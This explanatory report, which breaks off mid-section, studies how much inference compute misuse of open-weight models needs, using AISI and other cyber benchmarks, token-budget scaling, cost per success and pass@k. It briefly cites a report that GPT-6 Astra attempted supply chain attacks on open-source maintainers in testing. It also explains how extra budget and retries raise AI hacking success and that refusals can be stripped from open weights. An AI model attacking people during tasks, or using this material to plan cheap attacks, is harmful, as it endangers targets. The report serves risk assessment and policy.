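# How much inference compute misuse of open-weight models requires

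## What inference compute is and how misuse capability is tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer has already paid to train it, but whoever runs it must supply the computing for each task, and hard tasks can take a lot. Whether the cost of running a capable model is a real barrier to misuse depends on how high it is. Very few people could afford a damaging cyberattack that took millions of dollars of computing, but a cost of fifty dollars would deter almost nobody.

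*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the cost of inference could be a barrier to misuse of open-weight models. When a capability comes from training, the developer pays for it once and everyone who downloads the model gets it free. When the same capability appears only in long, expensive runs, every user pays again on every task. Open-weight models of that kind would be less attractive to users and less dangerous as a means of spreading harmful capabilities. This conclusion holds only if the runs are expensive. The essay also weakens it by noting that a user can spend very heavily on a few important tasks and nothing extra on the rest. Someone planning a single intrusion does not need to run a model at the scale of a chatbot company. The strength of the barrier therefore depends on how fast success rises with spending on the tasks an attacker cares about.

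### Basic terms

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. The glossary in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* distinguishes open-weight models, whose parameters alone are public, from open-source models, whose code and training data are public too. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which Chinese developers released in 2026, are open-weight. Much of the evidence on misuse comes from AISI, a government body that has tested leading models since 2023.

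Open weights matter here because a developer cannot monitor how people use a downloaded copy or withdraw it, as AISI noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, often with little effort.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer performs. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. Training compute is the arithmetic used to produce a model. Inference compute is the arithmetic used to run the finished model on a task, such as asking GLM-5.2 to find the mistake in a page of code. Existing rules, such as the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, count training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute governance as a whole in terms of training compute.

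Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long or rare one may be several. Many AI companies charge by the token, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as a way to account for inference compute.

A token budget is the most tokens a model may use in one attempt at a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, counted everything the model read, everything it wrote and its intermediate reasoning. These totals grow quickly because a model working through a long task rereads its own history at each step, so a model that uses 100 million tokens has written fewer than 100 million new ones.

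### From tokens to FLOP

Two standard approximations connect the size of a model to the compute it uses. Let N be the number of active parameters, meaning the parameters that the model uses for each token. Let D be the number of tokens in the training data and T the number of tokens that the model processes in a run. Then:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

The factor of 2 arises because each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training repeats that calculation and adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much compute, or four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six.

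In many large models, the active parameters are a small part of the total. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, needs about as much arithmetic per token as a 40-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters, but it needs far more memory.

If the developer trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 100 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1/450,000 of the training compute. The parameter count cancels out, so the ratio of run compute to training compute is T / 3D, where T is the number of tokens in the run and D is the number of training tokens. A run therefore matches the training compute only when it processes three times as many tokens as training did, which is 45 trillion here.

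These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The approximation leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows as the text gets longer. It can also overestimate compute, because software can store earlier calculations so that rereading old text takes much less compute than reading it the first time. Estimating compute from a token budget also requires knowing the model, since 100 million tokens take ten times as many FLOP in a model with ten times the active parameters.

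### Ways of spending inference compute

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a loop that lets it act repeatedly. With a scaffold, a model can write a small program, run it, read any error message and try a correction. People usually call the combination of model and scaffold an agent.

One way to use more inference compute is to let a single attempt run longer, so the agent can explore and recover from mistakes. Another is repeated sampling, which means running the same task several times and keeping any success. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied repeated sampling as a separate way to scale up inference. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10,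 or about 65%.

A user can keep the successful attempts only if they can recognise them. A verifier is any check that shows whether an attempt has succeeded. A combination lock is a simple verifier because it opens only with the right combination. Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts directly improved performance in areas such as coding and formal proof, where a computer can check the answers. Without such a check, a user may well have the right answer among a hundred attempts and be unable to pick it out.

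Verifiers also affect long single attempts. In one arm of their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model only that they had saved its answer. In the other, they told it whether the answer was correct and let it continue if it was wrong. Their cyber results all come from set-ups close to the second arm. The model learned when it had succeeded but got no hints of partial progress. This feedback favours the model, but it is perhaps less artificial in hacking than elsewhere, because an agent can often test for itself whether an exploit works.

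Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. AISI made no special effort to elicit performance when it compared open-weight and closed models, and acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* uses a measure that the security firm Irregular proposed, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $5 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $25. The figure depends on when the evaluator stops each attempt. It is lowest at an intermediate budget, because a very small budget produces almost no successes and much of a very large one is spent on agents that continue long after a fatal mistake.

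### What "requires" means

The amount of inference compute that misuse requires can be determined only for a specific task, target success rate, model, and level of user skill.

Of these, the task probably has the largest effect on how much compute is needed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens that agents needed on cyber and software tasks with the time that skilled people take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, but the range is too large for any single figure to describe the compute that "hacking" requires.

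The success rate matters because a company selling an automated service needs it to work nearly every time, while an attacker who can try again at little cost may be content with one success in ten, provided the failures do not raise an alarm. The model matters too. AISI has found that newer models get further on the same number of tokens, so an estimate made for one release goes out of date with the next.

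A novice can buy a longer run as easily as an expert can, but skill can reduce the number of tokens needed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens demanded no particular technical sophistication from the operator. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that compares agents with humans in offensive operations, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. However, after its staff improved a scaffold, AISI reached the same success rate with a fraction of the tokens, so a skilled operator may spend much less than an unskilled one for the same result.

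A usable statement of capability names the model, the token budget, the scaffold, the success rate and the kind of task. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a 2025 model), given 2.5 million tokens per task and AISI's own simple scaffold, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's suite. Changing any of these conditions changes the estimate. For the same reason, AISI now treats capability as a curve over compute instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound.

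### The tests

Most of the published evidence on cyber misuse comes from four sets of tests. The strongest closed models have already been tested on all four, and Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that those models were rapidly outpacing the older, isolated exercises. Open-weight models still fail large parts of the harder tests, so those tests remain informative about them.

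Each of AISI's narrow cyber tasks is a self-contained security exercise that tests one skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation or cryptography. Many are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a hidden string, the "flag". The flag serves as the verifier, since a model that submits the right string has almost certainly solved the exercise. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a human would normally need to solve them. It uses 70 of the suite's 96 tasks for comparisons with older models.

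| Level | Human experience | Typical person | Tasks, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little or no security knowledge | Data analyst or engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | Opportunistic cyber criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | Ransomware developer | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | Veteran with deep knowledge of attack and defence | 8 |

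The levels describe a human who could do the task unaided, not the person operating the model. AISI also assigns each task a completion time. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. AISI often caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, and says this understates what recent models can do.

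**The Last Ones.** Single exercises don't test whether a model can link many steps together, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The Last Ones is a range that imitates a corporate network of about 20 hosts in four subnets, and the attack on it has 32 steps. AISI usually allows 100 million tokens per run and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that complete all 32. The model starts with access to the network, and the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

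In its first report on the range, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it. AISI raised the estimate to 20 hours in later reports, beginning with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers its spring 2026 tests of an Anthropic model. Any conversion of steps into hours therefore depends on which estimate is used. The steps also differ in length. In the first report, AISI equated 22 of the 32 steps (69%) with roughly 6 of the 14 hours (43%).

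*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions, in six categories that include forensics and cryptography. The tasks are public, so other researchers can repeat the test. Each task's difficulty is measured by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times also tracked difficulty for models. In 2024, no model working without guidance solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but current models far exceed that limit.

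Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks for Cybench to reduce the risk that models had seen the solutions in training. Those tasks are no longer recent for models trained in 2026, so high scores on Cybench deserve more caution than high scores on AISI's private tasks. Studies also use different versions of Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 39 challenges, allowed three answers per attempt and averaged three attempts at each challenge. It set the budget in dollars and counted any attempt that exceeded it as a failure.

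*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, using 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the test does not measure the ability to discover new flaws. Automatic checks grade progress on 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target.

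The headline score is easy to misread because it includes partial credit. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on the public benchmark.

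Lee and Brumley limited each attempt to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of model reasoning plus one use of a tool. They rejected a dollar limit because prices differ so much between providers, and a time limit because some providers' systems respond more slowly. A turn limit makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't fix the cost of an attempt, since a turn can be short or very long. There is no fixed rate for converting between AISI's token limits, Kassianik and colleagues' dollar limits and ExploitBench's turn limits, so the conversion requires records of what each model used.

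## What longer runs add

An agent rarely solves a hard task with its first idea. With a small token budget, it may have to stop when that idea fails. With a larger one, it can examine more of the target, abandon an approach, fix mistakes in its own code and return to something it passed over earlier. The extra tokens give the model no new knowledge, so they help only if it uses them to do something it has not tried.

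Until late 2025, most models could not sustain progress over long runs. Irregular, in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, traced the problem to planning, memory and recovery from errors. Over thousands of interactions, models drifted from the goal into unrelated work. They lost track of the network they were in, because a long run produces much more text than a model can read at once (its context window). They also kept retrying approaches that had already failed. They were often good at small steps, such as writing a correct command, but poor at choosing which step to take. For models with these weaknesses, a bigger budget mostly led to more of the same mistakes, so evaluators could keep budgets small without missing much.

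### The AISI and Irregular study

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published a joint test of whether small budgets were still adequate. Each organisation tested models released up to and including November 2025 on a subset of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the models condense their earlier history so that runs could continue after the context window filled up.

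Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. They benefited from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluations typically allow, and they solved some tasks that no model had solved before. About 8% of AISI's tasks, or five or six of roughly 70, were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The exact percentage is uncertain because so few tasks are involved, but they were among the harder ones, which matter most for judging danger.

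The runs were cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while runs on a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 each.

AISI and Irregular acknowledged that they had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that larger samples could shift the curves and their plateaus. They also could not separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the model's. However, models in the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget, which suggests that this ability depends largely on the model.

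Later work has not found the top of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues looked at ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of AISI's narrow cyber tasks. They measured how fast each model was still improving over the last doubling of its budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below one point was counted as a plateau. None of the ten models had plateaued at 50 million tokens. AISI reported in July 2026 that the latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million tokens.

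### Log-linear scaling

In the March study, AISI's success rates rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)

Here b is the gain per doubling. People call this pattern log-linear scaling because it forms a straight line when the budget axis is logarithmic.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could move it past a threshold in a risk assessment. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so the gain of 25 percentage points averages about 5.4 points per doubling. The line through AISI's two points is as follows:

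| Token budget | Success rate | Extra tokens for the latest 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | – |
| 4 million | 10% | 2 million |
| 8 million | 16% | 4 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 8 million |
| 32 million | 27% | 16 million |
| 64 million | 32% | 32 million |

Each row adds the same amount of success but takes twice as many extra tokens as the row before. On this line, a 50% success rate would take about 660 million tokens and a 75% rate about 16 billion. The line can't go past 100%, and it may well bend long before that. Still, it shows how a modest budget can achieve much of what a model can do while the last part stays very expensive. AISI's average run cost about $10, in the range where further gains were still cheap.

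The curve is probably smooth because it mixes many tasks. A single task often needs a minimum amount of work, below which an agent has almost no chance of completing it. AISI's comparison of tokens with human working time supports this. It uses the fewest tokens that any agent needed on each of 78 AISI cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. These token counts grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

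Because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task, wasteful runs alone can't explain the trend. Each increase in the token budget lets models complete another group of longer tasks. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly across orders of magnitude in the tokens they need, the overall success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks the evaluator chose, and it may not hold for another suite.

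### Why cost per success falls and then rises

Cost per success equals C / p, where C is the average amount spent per attempt under a given cap and p is the share of attempts that succeed. C and p both rise with the cap, but at different rates.

In an invented example, one attempt in a hundred succeeds when spending is capped at $1 per attempt, so a success costs $100. With a $10 cap, a quarter of attempts succeed at an average spend of $8, and the cost per success drops to $32. With a $100 cap, 40% succeed, but failed attempts run much longer and the average spend is $60, so a success costs $150. The cost per success is lowest where increasing spending per attempt by 1% increases the success rate by 1%.

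AISI and Irregular each plotted this curve for difficult challenges and found that cost per success fell and then rose, as expected. An evaluator who calculates cost per success only at a very generous cap will therefore overestimate the cost of attacks. But the cap that minimises cost per success can leave the hardest tasks unsolved. A risk assessment needs the whole curve, or at least the lowest cost per success and a measure of what the model can solve with a large budget.

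### A better model or a bigger budget

AISI's study of multi-step attacks compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance again rose log-linearly with the token budget, with no plateau in the tested range. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

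In the same study, eighteen months of model development added far more than a tenfold increase in budget did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Even if GPT-4o had gained the full 59% from a tenfold increase, it would have averaged only 2.7 steps at 100 million tokens. At one extra step per tenfold increase, it would have needed roughly a hundred million times its original budget to match Opus 4.6. The same 59% gain would add nearly six steps for Opus 4.6. On this evidence, the gain from a bigger budget is proportional to what a model can already do, so a weak model gains little.

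Results on the industrial range follow the same pattern. The most recent models in the study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the range's seven steps, and the best run reached three. By May 2026, AISI had reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both ranges, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on the industrial range.

A strong model still needs enough tokens. AISI reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of them could complete the attack. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on this range at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently at the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

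McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive generations of models. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. On the cyber tasks, newer models reached more tasks, especially hard ones, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on each. Across all the benchmarks, the gains in reach and consistency were more regular than the reductions in token use. However, AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

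The cost barrier Ord describes applies only to gains from longer runs, not to gains from better models, so each new open-weight release can lower it.

### Time horizons

Steps on a range are hard to compare with scores on separate exercises. Researchers often use a time horizon instead, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. They give each task a human completion time, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

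probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β log t))

Here t is the human time, and α and β are the values that best fit the model's results. The 50% horizon is the t at which the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because the model must be more reliable. The statistical critique *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 software tasks and treats the whole curve as a more complete summary than its 50% point.

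Lyptus Research, which Peters describes as an Australian not-for-profit in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, applied the method to offensive security. Its study drew on 291 tasks and tests with ten security professionals. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's July 2026 estimates use 80% horizons, so the two organisations' hours in the table below are not directly comparable.

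| Source | What it measured | Success rate | Change in budget | Change in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 million to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours |
| AISI | One recent frontier model | 80% | 2.5 million to 50 million | About 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| AISI | The current frontier | 80% | 2.5 million to 50 million | About 2 to 14 hours |

The Lyptus figure probably overstates the effect of the budget alone. According to a summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the researchers re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed at 2 million tokens, and the model might have solved some of them on a second try without a larger budget. The 10.5-hour estimate also depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data, since the longest task in the benchmarks the summary lists takes 6.8 hours.

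AISI's 14-hour figure has the same weakness, since the longest task in its suite takes 12 hours. In May, AISI wrote that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The July estimates use a different fitting method, which produces a number but doesn't make up for the lack of longer tasks. There is much stronger evidence that longer runs increase the horizon than for the size of the increase.

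The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both are shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which covered models from late 2024 to February 2026. The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models gain more from additional tokens.

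Using twenty times the tokens raised the frontier horizon from 2 to 14 hours, or about 2.8 doublings. At the rate AISI measured with the small budget, model development would take six to eight months to produce the same gain. The larger budget produces it immediately, but the user has to pay for the extra tokens on every task. A bigger budget looks more valuable here than it did in the range study, perhaps because these models are newer and use long runs better than GPT-4o could.

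### Where the gains run out

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes, including ciphers and digital signatures. The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second has 142 schemes for which the researchers generally found no published practical attack, and it includes deliberately weakened versions of them. A program checks whether each attack works. The researchers gave Mythos 5, the strongest model in their comparison, two hours of working time per task, then repeated the whole benchmark with sixteen hours per task.

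Eight times as much time raised Mythos 5's first-tier successes from 42 to 47 out of a possible 49. The second tier had more room for improvement, so it is a better guide to the effect of the extra time. There, the number of schemes that Mythos 5 broke in at least one version rose 23%, from 61 to 75. Counting each version separately, successes rose from 119 to 164, with 57 new ones and 12 losses that the researchers attribute to chance.

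Fluri and colleagues read the records to see what the extra hours had contributed. In about 49 of the 57 new successes, the two-hour run had already found the weakness, and the model used the remaining time to find a workable method, finish a long search, or write and correct its code. Most of the additional successes against second-tier schemes at full strength exploited faults in the published code rather than the underlying design. More time helped the model finish attacks it already understood, but seldom gave it a new insight. The model failed another 386 tasks under both budgets, many of them because the necessary computation would take far longer than sixteen hours. In a meaningful fraction, however, it had found a genuine break and failed only to turn it into a working attack, and the researchers suggest that modest human help could have completed some of these. A skilled user might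 therefore complete more attacks with a long run than the model did alone.

Longer runs have helped less on software tasks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then. METR found that the model kept using the tokens productively, but its performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising the budget of Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own finding extends to all software engineering.

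Opus 4.5 was also one of the ten models that were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's cyber tasks, so the difference must come from the tasks or the set-up. AISI's cyber tests let agents continue after a wrong answer, which may account for part of the difference. Without that chance, an agent that submits a faulty solution early can't benefit from its remaining tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of more tokens varied even among software benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real programming problems, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. Because the second gain came from a much smaller increase in budget, the difference is larger per tenfold increase, at about 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro and about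 9 on TerminalBench. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, rose very little between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, offensive security is among the areas where long runs help most, and misuse that gives the model no clear feedback may benefit much less.

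Some reports of diminishing returns are consistent with log-linear scaling, in which each doubling of time adds the same gain. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark built from historical software vulnerabilities, found that agents improved substantially when their time rose from 30 to 60 minutes and less when it rose from 60 to 90. Log-linear scaling would also produce a smaller second gain, because going from 60 to 90 minutes is only about 0.6 of a doubling.

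*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides stronger evidence that long runs eventually lose their value. It measured four agent systems on four benchmarks at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and scored them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. It compared them with repeated sampling, which gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. This is because a side that makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other will have the best attempt ten times out of eleven.

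Every agent produced better solutions as its budget grew. By the largest budgets, though, all of them were gaining less than 400 points overall per tenfold increase. Continuing a long run then added less than using the same tokens for new attempts would have. The budget at which this happened varied by system and task, so no single run length is best for all of them.

### How far the curves apply to open-weight models

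Most of these curves come from closed models. McFadyen and colleagues tested only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fluri and colleagues included the open-weight GLM-5.2 in their two-hour tests but ran only the closed model Mythos 5 for sixteen hours.

The few results for open-weight models suggest a similar pattern. *When Agents Slow Down* found the same general curve in four sizes of Qwen3.5. Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved more capture-the-flag exercises with more inference compute, which they estimated by applying lower spending limits to completed runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) included GLM 5.1 in tests that allowed up to 32 times the usual time limit, but on general command-line tasks instead of attacks.

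The slope may still differ, because models vary widely in their ability to use a long run. An open-weight model like the closed models of early 2025 would gain little from 50 million tokens, but one like those of November 2025 would gain a lot. Lyptus Research estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder. If the same lag applied to the ability to use long runs, open-weight models would have acquired it by about mid-2026.

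## What repeated attempts and better scaffolding add

A user whose agent is stuck can stop the run and start again. *When Agents Slow Down* found that, at large enough budgets, starting a new attempt gains more than continuing an old one. However, a new attempt helps only if it can go differently from the last and the target allows a second try.

### The pass@k formula

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

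pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A lower chance per attempt needs proportionally more attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Making more attempts raises the chance of succeeding at least once, but it doesn't lower the average cost per success. If an attempt costs $2 and works 10% of the time, that cost is $20 whether the user is prepared to make five attempts or five hundred.

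Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Brown and colleagues used the standard estimator. If n attempts at a task produced c successes, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, 36 of the 66 possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is about 45%. The estimator works only when k is no larger than n, so any figure for hundreds of attempts that is based on a dozen is an extrapolation.

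In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the real programming problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. In the same scaffold, five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost less than a third as much.

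### Why attempts tend to fail together

The formula applies to one task at a time, and its result is too high if p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a suite 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Its average success rate is 25%, for which the formula gives a pass@10 of 94%. The true figure is about 50%, because ten attempts solve nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

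Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how this affects the average over a whole suite. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. The average improves much more slowly, because a small number of very hard tasks soon account for nearly all the remaining failures. If enough tasks have a p close to zero, the average follows a power law:

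−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^−b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Once the average is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. Doubling the number of attempts halves that share if b = 1, but reduces it by only about a fifth if b = 0.3, which implies many more near-impossible tasks.

The same pattern appears in security exercises. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the GPT-5 model, twice on 104 web-hacking exercises. It solved 70 each time. If Codex had the same independent 67% chance of solving every exercise on each run, it would be expected to solve about 93 at least once and 47 both times. It actually solved 81 at least once and 59 both times. Chance still mattered a good deal, since Codex solved 22 exercises in only one of the two runs, but the second run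 added only 11 new solutions rather than the expected 23 or so.

Attempts also resemble one another because the same model makes all of them. If it misreads a program on the first attempt, it will probably misread it on the second. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found this kind of repeated error even in school arithmetic.

 The 2026 paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 35 × 43 wrong again and again in one type of problem.

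*UpSkill* (2026) proposes discounting k for this correlation to get an "effective number of attempts". Survey statisticians use a similar discount:

effective attempts = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between attempts, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, ten attempts are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and even unlimited attempts are equivalent to no more than five. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why varying the attempts can matter as much as making more of them.

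Switching models adds some variety, but different models fail on many of the same tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of coding requests. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 chains. If the models had failed independently, the expected number would have been 0.2. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found a similar overlap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The best system solved 396, and the top ten together solved 449.

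On some tasks, a model's success rate can stay at zero even after thousands of attempts. Brown and colleagues gave eight small models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competitive programming tasks, and none of the models solved any. They suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. 10,000 failures on a problem don't prove that the chance of success per attempt is zero, but they make a chance above about 0.03% unlikely. By contrast, repeated attempts raised the share of the same problems solved by the similarly small Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1%.

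The chance of success per attempt, p, can be tiny on a long task even when a model is fairly good at each part. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 80% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes the task about once in 1,300 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in five. A moderate improvement in the model can therefore raise the chance of completing a long attack more than a hundredfold increase in attempts would.

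*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's pre-release tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Based on a curve fitted to the results, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per task to reach 75% on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. On five cyber ranges, neither gpt-oss nor OpenAI's stronger closed model o3 ever succeeded without hints. Both models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

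### Why the verifier matters

After repeated sampling, the user still has to find the good attempt. In Brown and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. Without a verifier, the best result from voting or from a model that scored the answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote will never choose a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

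If a verifier rejects a correct solution, this mostly wastes money, because the user can keep trying until the verifier accepts another correct one. But if it accepts a wrong solution, the user stops searching in the false belief that the problem is solved.

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and f the chance that it is wrong but accepted anyway. If the user stops at the first accepted attempt, then:

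chance that the accepted attempt is correct = p / (p + f)

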